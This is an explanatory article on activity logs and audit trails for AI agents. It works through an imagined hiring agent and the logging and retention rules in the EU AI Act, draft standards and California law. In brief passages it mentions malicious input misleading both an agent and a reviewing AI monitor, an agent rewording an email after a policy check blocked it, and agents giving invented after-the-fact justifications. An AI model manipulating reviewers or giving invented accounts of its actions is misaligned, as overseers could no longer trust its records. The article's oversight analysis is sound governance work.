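# Activity logs, audit trails and record-keeping for AI agents

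## What an activity record of an AI agent is

An activity record of an AI agent is a stored account of which programs the agent called, with what inputs and results, at what time and on whose authority. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling software tools, with limited human direction between steps. Most current agents are built around a language model, which only produces text. The agent acts when a surrounding program converts that text into a tool call, a single request to a program outside the model, such as a database query, an email or a payment. A log entry records one such event. The entry's payload is the full content behind it, such as the prompt, the document or the database's reply. A company may store the payload with the entry, store it elsewhere or throw it away.

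An agent chooses its steps as it runs, and it may use different tools in a different order on two runs of the same request (Mishra and Sharad, 2026, *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*). The record is therefore often the only way to find out which steps it took, whereas someone who has a conventional program's code and input can usually work out afterwards what the program did.

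### The parties

Even a simple agent involves several organisations and people. A model provider trains the language model. The agent's provider builds a system around that model and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses the system under its own authority. Each tool has an owner, such as the firm that runs the mail service. The user gives the agent its task. The affected person bears the consequences, often without having instructed the agent or known that one was involved.

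*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) and *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) both use "deployer" for the party that operates the system and serves it to users. In legal terms, that party may well be the provider. One company can also hold two roles. Shavit and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant for which OpenAI develops the model and also runs part of the system that a second firm resells.

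Records of an agent's activity depend on who can see what. Chan and colleagues note that the party running the agent can in principle see every input and output, though it may choose not to keep them. A tool's owner sees only the requests that reach its own service. The affected person usually sees only the result.

### One application, step by step

An imaginary company screens job applicants with an agent bought from a software firm. The agent handles 2,000 applications a day and logs 25 actions for each, which makes 50,000 log entries a day, or about 18 million a year if it runs every day. Twenty-five is fairly low. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports tens to a few hundred trace entries for a typical run, and 64 for one representative run of a database assistant. Those counts include model calls and structural entries as well as tool calls. At 64 entries per application, the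 company would have 128,000 a day.

One person applies for a job as warehouse supervisor. The agent opens the CV in the company's document store and queries the applicant database for the job's requirements and the person's earlier applications. The job requires a forklift licence, so the agent delegates that check, along with some of its authority, to a second agent at an outside verification firm. The second agent searches a licence register and replies that it found no match. The first agent scores the applicant 41 out of 100, below the company's threshold of 60. It shows a recruiter a proposed rejection, and the recruiter clicks "approve". The agent then calls the mail service, which delivers the rejection. Model calls, retries and file conversions make up the rest of the 25.

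An ordinary application log, the kind a developer gets without asking for anything special, might keep the following.

| Step | What the log would probably hold | What an investigator could not learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the CV | Time, file name, success | Which text the agent extracted from the file |
| Queries the database | Time, the agent's account, response time | What the agent asked for and what came back |
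| Delegates the licence check | An outgoing request, success | The instructions to the second agent, the register it searched and the name it searched for |
| Scores the applicant | A model call and its length | The basis of the score and the version of the model and its instructions |
| Asks the recruiter | A click under the recruiter's account | What the recruiter had on screen, and whether the click covered this email |
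| Sends the rejection | Recipient, time, delivery code | Who or what permitted the rejection, and within what limits |

The middle column is accurate. However, if the applicant does hold a forklift licence and complains, the company can show that a check took place but not whether the second agent misspelled the name.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a log covers an action and whether the action is recoverable from it. A log that notes a database call but omits the query and the returned data covers the action without making it recoverable. The paper also proves a result about machine-checkable rules, such as "no rejection without a recruiter's prior approval". If checking the rule requires a field that none of the relevant entries contain, compliance is undecidable, and more entries of the same sort will not help. Missing steps cause a similar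 problem. In one of the paper's scenarios, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, the agent rewords it, and a person approves the second version. A log of only the final email would not distinguish this from a run in which nothing was blocked.

A subtler difficulty with delegation is telling which instruction led to an action. Suppose one recruiter has told the agent to fill the warehouse job and another has told it to search old applications for a different vacancy. Both tasks read the same database through the same account. Mishra and Sharad prove that if no field links an action to the instruction behind it, several different assignments of actions to instructions fit exactly the same log. (Their printed example doesn't show this, because sorting its six events by run or by tool gives identical groups, but the general argument doesn't depend on the example.) The result is close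 to true by definition, but it means the company must record the delegation in the entry when the action happens, because anyone working from timestamps later can only guess.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) compares two invented log entries for emails that an agent sent outside a firm. The first entry cites a permission issued by a separate authorization server. That server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment, and the mail gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15, so records from three different systems agree. The second entry contains only a confirmation from the agent's own chat window, and the server's log holds no matching permission. If the firm's policy requires such a permission and the server's log is complete, the second email broke the policy. The second entry supports only the claim that the interface logged a confirmation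 under the user's account. The recruiter's click in the warehouse rejection is the same kind of confirmation. Even a proper authorization record, the part of the log that shows who or what permitted an action and within what limits, would not show what the recruiter understood when approving.

Published descriptions of agents also cover monitoring more often than ways to stop an agent or challenge its actions. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public papers and documents and found monitoring or traces clearly described in 37. Only 6 made clear at what point a person or a rule could stop the agent, and only 1 clearly described a way to challenge an action. They chose the sample for its technical detail, report no check by a second coder, and could not see undisclosed controls, so the counts show what gets published rather than which controls companies have.

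### Debugging data, activity logs, audit trails and business records

People use "log" for four things that differ in purpose and in how much anyone can rely on them.

Debugging data is any data that helps a developer find a fault. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists the usual contents: model calls, tool calls, reads and writes to the agent's memory, step counts, the amount of text processed, error rates and delays. Mishra and Sharad observe that products such as LangSmith and Langfuse typically show developers this data for a single application. The verification firm's half of the licence check would therefore normally be missing. Developers lose little by sampling this data, cutting it short or overwriting it.

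An activity log is a running account of what the system did. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this an audit log and defines it in its glossary as "a chronological record of system activities", which does not require the log to include any approvals. The draft international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists the possible parts of an entry as a timestamp, a source, a code for the type of event, the payload and a severity level. Voting on the draft closed in February 2026.

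*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the people who own and approve them. Tamper-evident means that later changes can be detected, though not necessarily prevented. The paper's trails follow a model through training, approval and release, whereas an agent's audit trail follows an action from request and authorization to effect. The company needs both, because to explain a score from March it has to know which model and instructions were in use then, and who approved them. In the paper's bank scenario, that sort of information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

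Existing agent tools mostly don't go this far. The 2026 survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no mention of tamper evidence or signing in the descriptions of the tracing systems it compared, so a reader has to trust whoever holds the trace.

A business record is a different category because its purpose and the law define it, whatever its technical form. The Digital Preservation Coalition quotes the international standard on records management, which refers to information maintained "as evidence and as an asset", under legal obligations or in the course of business. For example, a US federal rule requires employers to preserve application forms and other hiring records for one year after the record is made or the personnel action is taken, whichever is later (eCFR, *Preservation of records made or kept*).

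The categories overlap, and companies are likely to get into trouble where they do. The applicant's score of 41 is debugging data to an engineer investigating why scores dropped on Tuesday, but on a natural reading of the US rule it is also a record having to do with hiring. If the company keeps the score only in a debugging store that is automatically emptied every two weeks, it may unintentionally destroy a record it had to keep.

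### Four uses, and why they conflict

The same 50,000 daily entries have to serve four uses: running the system, overseeing it, proving compliance and settling disputes.

The engineers who keep an agent running need detailed records, but only for a short time. When the database starts returning errors, an engineer needs the exact query, the reply and the state of the surrounding system, but has little use for them once the fault is fixed. Sampling is reasonable for this purpose. Recording one run in ten in detail will show that the mail service has slowed down, though it will leave 1,800 of the day's 2,000 applicants without a detailed record.

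Oversight depends on a few signals that arrive in time to act on. If the agent proposes rejecting half of the applications and one recruiter reviews all the proposed rejections in an eight-hour day, the recruiter has less than 29 seconds for each. A supervisor would want to know how long the recruiter had each case open and how often the recruiter disagreed with the agent. An engineer has little reason to collect either. Shavit and colleagues expected that people would not keep up with agents' logs and suggested having a second AI system review them, but warned that the same malicious input might mislead both the agent and the reviewing system.

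When records are used to prove compliance, it matters more that they are complete than that they are detailed. An auditor who tests whether a recruiter approved every rejection needs all the rejections, the approvals, the version of the rule in force and some assurance that no case is missing, but mostly doesn't need the text of the CVs. The rule or the audit cycle, rather than the engineers, determines how long the records are kept.

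In a dispute, by contrast, every detail of one applicant's case matters, including the CV as the agent read it, and the dispute may arise a year or more later. Some harms take even longer to surface. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that continually finds, interviews and hires candidates. Bias in its choices could be hard to identify and become entrenched, and the worst of it might show only when someone compares many companies. They conclude that logs may have to be kept for a significant time after the agent that produced them is no longer in use.

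Keeping everything for the longest of these periods is a poor solution because the store would fill with the personal data of people who never got the job. Shi and DiFranzo warn that developers and auditors could also see worker actions, private records and credentials that they do not need. They propose keeping one common record of each action and deriving a separate view for each audience, all tied to the same identifier. The developer then gets the full sequence, while the applicant gets the action that concerned them, the authority claimed for it, the responsible organisation and a way to seek correction. The ISO/IEC draft would similarly require organisations to consider stakeholders' different purposes when protecting logged information. This seems right, but somebody has to decide those purposes before the agent starts work, when the company knows least about what will go wrong.

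### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

Two papers did much to set out the idea of agent records as a matter of governance. The earlier one, by Shavit and colleagues, is an OpenAI white paper that suggested seven practices for keeping agents safe and accountable. It asked the operator of the system to give the user a "ledger of actions". The attraction was cost: a ledger slows an agent down far less than a request for approval at every step. The price is that the user finds out afterwards, so the paper added that actions open only to later review should be easier to reverse. (A rejection email is not.)

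The white paper also proposed showing users the inputs an agent receives from tools and other agents, partly so that they could notice an outsider manipulating it. Users would see the reasoning the agent writes while working towards an action as well. The paper cautioned that models do not always rely on this reasoning, and that asking an agent afterwards to justify itself is likely to produce an invented explanation. It suggested giving each running agent a unique identifier, traceable to the person or firm behind it. Identification would stay optional in many settings, but a tool's owner could require it before handling money or private data.

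Chan and colleagues considered investigators, regulators and researchers as well as users. They proposed identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, which they defined as records of certain inputs and outputs that an agent exchanges with users or tools. The logs could also record changes to the agent, its use of memory, its running time and the computing power it used. They suggested that tool owners could keep logs too, since the operator's log may better show how a tool changes the agent's behaviour, while the tool owner's log may better show the effects of the tool itself. The level of detail should rise with the risk, from summaries or samples to a full record of behaviour in high-risk settings.

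Much of the paper concerns the dangers of its proposal. If an agent handles a large part of someone's affairs, a log of the agent is close to a log of the person, and governments or companies could use it for surveillance. The paper therefore recommends limiting access to the least detail and the fewest records that a legitimate purpose requires, and it does not call for immediate adoption. Neither paper is legally binding, but the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have event recording built in.

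## Checking what European Union law requires

The EU AI Act requires event logs only for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, so a company must first classify its agent. It then has to work out whether it is the agent's provider or its deployer, and which logs it controls. The law firm Cooley points out that the Act also covers firms based outside the EU if they sell AI in the EU or people there use their AI's output. Suppose the company with the warehouse vacancy hires in the EU.

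### When the duties start

The logging duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Guides written before the summer of 2026 often give the old date.

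The duties were delayed mainly because the technical standards were late. The Commission had wanted to tie the new dates to the standards, but the legislators chose fixed dates. Paul Weiss, another law firm, notes that the duties will therefore start whether or not the standards are ready.

Cooley interprets the Act to mean that a provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the deadline can keep selling it without new obligations until the design changes significantly. An agent may soon lose this exemption, because providers often replace the language model inside it. A replacement might well count as a significant change, though the Act has no specific rule on it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

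### Is the agent high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside conformity check. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is on the Annex III list. Point 4(a) of that list covers recruitment and selection, in particular analysing and filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

The most detailed interpretation of the list is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The privacy-software vendor Secure Privacy, in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, reports that consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission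 had apparently not adopted one by early December.

On this reading, the recruitment agent is high-risk. It gives the applicant a suitability score of 41, and the European Commission counts suitability scores among the outputs that bring a system within point 4(a). The recruiter's click doesn't change this, because human involvement doesn't alter what the system is for. In one of the draft's examples, a matching tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even though recruiters can overrule it, because its scores are a main input to the decision.

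Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list. A provider may use the exemption if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. In its reading, a system that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for the decision, and scoring is more than a procedural task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person. The recruitment agent does this when it evaluates a person's ability to do a job.

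A lot of hiring software is not classed as high-risk. The draft's examples include software that schedules interviews, sorts CVs into a searchable database or sends acknowledgements. The provider must still document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The Commission tried to abolish the registration duty, but the legislators kept it.

It is less clear whether the licence check is exempt. The draft's examples of exempt systems also include software that looks up an applicant's professional accreditation in an official register and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed". The verification firm's agent does almost exactly this, and as a separate product it could probably use the exemption. In the warehouse case, however, its "no match" result feeds into the score that leads to the rejection. The Commission would treat linked AI systems as one system if their joint outputs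 materially influence a decision about a person, and it specifically mentions agentic systems. The check would then lose the exemption and be part of a high-risk system.

The draft is unclear about how far this rule goes. It first limits the rule to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, and leaves the exemption open for parts that are separable and don't contribute to the decision. A later paragraph seems to rule out the exemption for any component of an agentic system (and cites the wrong paragraph in support). The narrower version makes more sense, since under the broader one a document converter could become high-risk merely because some agent uses it for an unrelated job.

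### An office agent that starts hiring

In the recruitment example, the software firm is the provider and the hiring company is the deployer. The hiring company could become a provider under Article 25(1) if it put its own name on the agent or modified it substantially. Adding a module that scores video interviews would probably be a substantial modification, but moving the pass mark from 60 to 55 presumably would not be if the provider had planned for customers to set it.

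Suppose another company buys a general-purpose office agent for emails, calendars and spreadsheets, and a personnel manager tells it to read incoming CVs and propose rejections. How the vendor described the product largely determines whether the vendor or the customer is the provider of a high-risk system.

If the vendor presented the agent as useful for almost anything and did not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat hiring as part of its intended purpose. The vendor would then have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start. Banning such uses in the terms of service would not change this if the vendor's examples or sales material promoted them. If the vendor had clearly excluded hiring in all its material, the customer would have changed the intended purpose and would become the provider itself.

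Under this second result, the customer would have to ensure that the agent has suitable logging, write instructions for it and put it through a conformity assessment, although another firm built the agent and may hold most of its logs. Article 25(2) normally obliges the original provider to help with information and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, as it did here. The customer would be wise to ask for the logs before the personnel manager starts, or to buy a product made for hiring.

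Hogan Lovells, also a law firm, calls the draft's approach "a very significant expansion" that could bring general chatbots and agents under the high-risk rules. The objection has some force. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, and the draft excludes reasonably foreseeable misuse from that purpose. Yet the draft relies on whether a use was reasonably foreseeable to decide what a vendor of a general product intended. Without that approach, though, a vendor could sell a hiring tool by calling it an office assistant. Until the Court rules, a vendor that doesn't want hiring customers would be safer leaving CV screening out of its demonstrations as well as its contracts.

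### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 is short. In the text published as the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. A manager who writes up the agent's week on Friday afternoon would not meet this requirement. The level of traceability must suit the system's intended purpose, and the system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

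- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider to monitor the system after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in operation

A substantial modification is a later change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

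The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for recruitment agents, although Spain's regulator has suggested log contents in guidance. It is therefore wrong to claim that the Act requires every agent to log, for example, the identity of each human reviewer.

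For the recruitment agent, the first purpose would cover a change of model or a sudden rise in "no match" replies from the licence register. The provider would want error rates from all its customers. The company would want to see how often its recruiters disagree with the agent.

It is less certain whether the system must record the name that the second agent typed into the licence register. All three purposes concern monitoring the system, and none mentions an individual who contests a decision, so a provider might argue that counting the "no match" replies is enough. The counterargument is that wrongful rejections can harm fundamental rights, which is a risk in the Act's sense, and that a count cannot separate misspelled names from missing licences. The argument for recording the name seems stronger, but the text doesn't settle the matter.

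### Whose logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that the system generates automatically, "to the extent such logs are under their control", and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Neither article explains what control means. If the software firm runs the recruitment agent on its own servers, the rule probably applies as follows.

| Log | Who probably controls it | Duty to keep it |
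|---|---|---|
| The agent's record of its steps, on the software firm's servers | Software firm | Article 19 |
| A copy that the company exports to its own storage | Company | Article 26(6) |
| The second agent's record of the licence search | Verification firm | Uncertain |
| The company's own database and mail logs | Company, or its mail supplier | Probably none under these articles, because the AI system did not generate them |

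A company that can view the logs only through the software firm's website is a borderline case, because it cannot stop the firm from deleting them. The contract should settle who keeps which logs, and exporting them regularly would be safer.

The third row is more worrying. Even if the verification agent counts as part of the high-risk system, neither the software firm nor the company controls its log, and the verification firm may be neither provider nor deployer of the combined system. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers of integrated tools about the information and technical access that it needs to comply, but does not mention log retention. Unless the agreement also covers retention, the record most likely to explain the rejection may be one that nobody has a clear duty to keep.

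activeMind.legal's *Article 19* requires providers to keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. The recruitment agent's logs come to about 9 million entries over six months. That period may be too short to reveal bias in hiring, but data protection law, chiefly the GDPR, limits how long the company may keep personal data. Banks and other financial institutions with governance duties under EU law keep the logs as part of their financial-services documentation.

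The technical documentation has a separate and much longer period. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the provider's list of duties, in which documentation under Article 18 and logs under Article 19 are separate items. Article 18 makes the provider keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. If the software firm first sells the agent in January 2028, it must be able to show until January 2038 how the agent was meant to work. As far as the AI Act is concerned, the log of a rejection on 10 March 2028 may disappear in September of that year. Vendors who advertise ten-year log storage as an AI Act requirement have mixed up the two. (There may be other reasons to keep logs longer, such as a claim under the Product Liability Directive.)

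### Instructions, access and fines

Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, by a developer of a log-signing tool, compares this to a technical integration guide. If the agent records the licence result as "status 3", the instructions should explain whether that means the person has no licence, the register was offline or the search returned several people. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the agent on the basis of these instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. Serious incidents bring further reporting duties.

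Under Article 21, a provider must give a competent authority access to the logs it controls if the authority makes a reasoned request. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes this access as a way to demonstrate that the system conforms with the law. Article 26(12) gives deployers a more general duty to cooperate with any action an authority takes over the system. It does not mention logs, but a deployer that refused to produce the only copy would have trouble showing that it had cooperated. Neither article requires companies to send their logs to an authority routinely.

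The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, Article 99(6) sets the maximum at whichever amount is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000 rather than €15 million. Help Net Security wrongly applies the "whichever is higher" rule to firms of every size. National authorities must keep the actual penalty proportionate.

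### What the draft standards add

Two draft standards deal with what Article 12 leaves open. ISO/IEC 24970 is the international draft on logging. prEN 18229-1, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is the logging part of their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international draft supplies the technical foundation, and the European draft builds on it and links it to the Act.

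The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 requires an organisation to consider risk when it decides which events to detect, which of them are relevant and which to log. For the recruitment agent, the licence search would probably rank near the top, because one wrong reply can end an application. Converting a CV from one file format to another would probably rank near the bottom, although the chance of garbling the CV is a reason to log failed conversions. The frequency of logging can also vary, for example by increasing during a cyberattack.

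It then groups the events that trigger a log entry under three headings. Normal operation includes software errors, unusual inputs, and users' requests and their outcomes. Automated monitoring includes signs of an attack, unwanted bias or model drift (a gradual change in how well the model fits its data). Human oversight covers interventions by people, such as a recruiter overruling a proposed rejection.

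The standard recommends ("should") that entries have a timestamp, and requires ("shall") that the timestamp be as accurate and precise as the type of event and its role demand. It also recommends that entries follow the order in which the events happened, where technically feasible. A one-second error hardly matters for the arrival of a CV, but it matters a good deal if the approval and the rejection email are less than a second apart and an auditor needs to know which came first.

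For providers, the draft would perhaps change documentation the most. They would have to explain and justify their criteria for choosing which events to log, the accuracy of their timestamps and any limits they set because of privacy or storage. They would also have to specify what happens when logging fails, such as when the log's memory is full. A provider could still decide not to record the text of licence searches, but it would have to write down why, and an investigator could later judge the reason. The draft also sets requirements for storage and for access by third parties, AI users and AI providers.

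According to the European draft, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running. The draft includes a clause on continually reassessing what to log. It organises events by the purposes in Article 12 and has separate provisions for remote biometric identification and for the instructions to deployers.

Neither text was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage, and the European draft had gone out for comment in May. The catalogue entry for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 gives a publication date of June 2027, less than six months before the hiring rules apply. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the only harmonised standard published by then was on quality management, and the others were still in development.

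A harmonised standard gains legal effect when the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. A system that conforms to the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. At present, a software firm has to argue from the general wording of Article 12 that its choice of events to log is adequate. Once a standard is cited, the firm could point to it, and an authority that disagreed would have to rebut the presumption. Following the standard would remain voluntary, and it would not excuse a deployer who deleted the logs too early, for example after a month.

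### Do the logs have to be tamper-proof?

Article 12 requires automatic recording of relevant events. It doesn't mention signatures, hashes or immutable storage, though some vendors of logging products tell customers that it requires cryptographic signatures or logs that nobody can alter. Articles 19 and 26(6) add a duty to keep the logs. A company that rewrote its logs would arguably breach that duty, but the articles don't prescribe a technique for proving that the logs are unaltered. The nearest general rule is Article 15 on cybersecurity, which requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance but doesn't specify how to protect the logs.

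The Help Net Security article makes a more careful version of the argument. It concedes that the words "tamper-proof" are missing, but argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have changed it unnoticed. It proposes signing each action with a key that the agent doesn't hold and linking each signature to the one before. It concludes that any system built on those principles will satisfy the aim of Article 12.

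Saying that unsigned logs have "no value" is too strong, because matching records from other systems can support an unsigned entry. The worry about silent changes is still reasonable, particularly where the company under investigation also runs the log server. The conclusion about Article 12 is also wrong. A correctly signed log that omits every occasion on which a recruiter overruled the agent would be hard to tamper with, but it could still fail to help the deployer monitor the system.

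The draft standards may bring log integrity closer to an explicit requirement. ISO/IEC 24970 would require organisations to identify what protection their logs need, and it lists checks for tampering as something logging can include. The European draft has a clause on log protection. Even so, a provider could reasonably defend choosing strict access controls and a separate copy instead of signatures under the international draft. Signing may well be worth the money for a system that rejects job applicants, but the vendor should present it as good practice, not as a requirement stated in Article 12.

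## Checking what United States and other national rules require

No US federal law, and apparently no state law, requires a company to log actions just because an AI agent took them. Duties to keep records come mostly from laws about personal data and about decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat. If the company with the warehouse vacancy also hires in California and Colorado, it must keep much of its agent's log because the agent screens applicants. The hiring rules would not apply if the agent only booked meeting rooms.

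California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, explicitly requires an audit trail, but for police reports. The law firm Pillsbury says it requires police to keep AI-generated drafts and edits, with audit trails that identify the contributors, the changes and the inputs used. An investigator would want similar records from the recruitment agent, but the law covers writing documents and doesn't extend to agents that search databases or send emails.

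New state laws on AI in hiring have been rare. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) follows selected bills in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Virginia. As of 3 August, it listed no employment measure enacted in those states' current sessions, though some California bills were still pending. A New York bill on high-risk AI decisions, including employment decisions, had failed.

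The federal one-year rule for hiring records applies whether a person or an agent does the screening. Finance and health care have their own record rules. Congress is considering bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. None had become law by early December 2026, so none requires anyone to keep agent logs.

### California's employment rules

California's rules on automated hiring have applied since 1 October 2025. Employment records, including automated-decision data, must be kept for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). The minimum was previously two years, according to Data Protection Report's *California's Anti-Employment Discrimination Regulations Now Include AI* (2025), which quotes the main provisions.

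These rules define an automated-decision system as a computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit. The listed examples include screening and recommending applicants. The recruitment agent therefore falls under the rules even though a recruiter approves every rejection. Databases and spreadsheets are exempt only if they don't make the decision themselves.

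The company must keep applications, selection criteria, automated-decision system data and other records that deal with an employment practice and affect an applicant. The regulation defines automated-decision system data as anything used in or resulting from applying the system, plus anything used to develop or customize the system for a particular employer. These requirements would probably apply to the warehouse applicant as follows.

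| Item | How the rules would classify it | Keep for four years? |
|---|---|---|
| The CV, and the text the agent extracted from it | Application, and data used in the system | Yes |
| The forklift requirement and the pass mark of 60 | Selection criteria | Yes |
| The company's own instructions to the agent, and any past hiring data used to adjust it | Data used to customize the system for one employer | Yes |
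| The name sent to the licence register, and the reply "no match" | Data used in the system, or resulting from it | Yes, but the verification firm may hold the only copy |
| The score of 41 and the proposed rejection | Data resulting from the system | Yes |
| The recruiter's approval and the rejection email | Other records affecting an applicant | Yes |
| The text the model wrote while working out the score | Data resulting from the system | Probably |
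| Response times and retries | Literally data resulting from the system, but with little bearing on the applicant | Unclear |
| The text that the model provider used to train the general language model | Neither used in this decision nor used to customize the system for this employer | Probably not |

The last row reflects a change from an earlier draft, which covered all data used to train the underlying model, as well as all inputs and outputs. *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, by Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, describes the final version as less burdensome and lists all three among the things employers no longer have to keep in full. This seems right for training data but seems to overstate the change for inputs and outputs. The final definition covers "any data used in or resulting from" the system's use, which the same article explains as "strictly inputs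 and outputs". The definition therefore appears to include all of them.

The rule mainly requires companies to preserve records, whereas Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a system to be able to record events. If the agent never stores the name it sent to the licence register, the company can argue that it had no record to preserve. An applicant's lawyer would reply that the name was still "data used in" the system and that the company chose to discard it. The text doesn't clearly settle this. The company's argument will be weaker if the software firm builds the agent to record events for the European market, because the agent will then create the same records about applicants in California.

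A computer can handle these amounts, but they are large for a personnel department. If all its applicants were in California, the company would hold about 73 million log entries after four years, covering 2.9 million applications, mostly from people it never hired. Data Protection Report expects the rules to affect applicants' records more than employees' records, since companies typically keep a wide range of files on current staff anyway.

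#### Whether the vendors must keep records too

The draft would have extended the retention duty to "any person who sells or provides" such a system. The final rules dropped this, so a software firm that only sells the agent has no retention duty under that wording. A firm that runs the screening for the company may have one, because California law can treat a business that acts for an employer as an employer. Waddell and colleagues explain that the rules now define such a business by whether it exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer. (The legal term for this business is the employer's "agent", which is unrelated to software agents.) In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that such a business can be directly liable for discrimination if it has at least five employees.

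Screening applicants is clearly a traditional employer task, and checking a forklift licence arguably is too, so the verification firm might also have to keep its record of the search. That argument about the firm's status is untested, so the company shouldn't rely on it. Data Protection Report suggests contracts that require vendors to retain the data or return it, which would be much easier to enforce. The company also couldn't blame the software for acting on its own, because another California law, AB 316, bars that defence.

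The rules also give employers a reason to keep records of testing. In a discrimination case, evidence of anti-bias testing is relevant, and so is a lack of it. Relevant factors include how recent and broad the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. Suppose the company tested the agent in January, found that it scored applicants with foreign licences too low, and later corrected the problem. If the company kept the test report but no record of the correction, the report could hurt the company more than it helps.

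### California's privacy rules

California's privacy regulations cover fewer hiring tools than its employment rules, because they apply only where technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) treat a decision as having human involvement only if the reviewer meets three conditions:

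- the reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- the reviewer analyses the output and any other relevant information
- the reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The recruiter in the warehouse case has the authority to reject the agent's proposal, but has less than half a minute for each case, which may not be enough time to read the CV, let alone question the licence check. If the recruiter just clicks "approve", the agent substantially replaces human decision-making, and the privacy rules on automated decisions apply.

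The company therefore needs records partly to show whether these rules apply to it. To argue that its recruiters are genuinely involved, it could also use the review times and disagreement rates that a supervisor would want, and a list of the documents each recruiter opened. The definition doesn't require a log of any of this, but without one the company would have little evidence beyond its written policy and the recruiters' recollections.

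The duties for automated decisions start on 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The most important one for logging is a right of access. As described in Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations* (2025), a person can ask for information about:

- the logic of the technology
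- how it processed their personal information to produce an output, and which outputs the business used
- the outcome of the decision
- the part that people played in it

A proper answer to the warehouse applicant would mention the score of 41, the pass mark, the failed licence check and the recruiter's approval. To give it, the company has to look up what the agent did in the applicant's case, which the general product manual doesn't cover. The right of access therefore indirectly creates a need for logs. Under the employment rules' four-year retention period, the main data will usually still exist.

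People can also opt out of automated decisions, except for some hiring decisions where the technology works as intended and doesn't discriminate. A company that relies on this exception would be wise to keep its test results, since it may have to show that the technology meets both conditions.

The regulations do set retention periods for three kinds of compliance records. None of them is a log of the agent's actions.

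The first is the record of people's requests and the company's responses, which the California Code of Regulations' *Record-Keeping* requires businesses to keep for at least 24 months. A simple ticket is enough if it shows the date and nature of the request and of the response, how the person made the request, and the basis for any refusal. This rule predates the new regulations, and the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) doesn't list it among the sections they amended.

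A business must also assess the risks before it uses automated technology for a significant decision. This duty began on 1 January 2026, a year before the rules on automated decisions. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *New Updates to CCPA Regulations* (2025), the business must keep the assessment for five years after completing it or for as long as the processing continues, whichever is later. If it uses an agent for ten years, it must keep the original assessment for all ten, even if the provider has replaced the language model several times.

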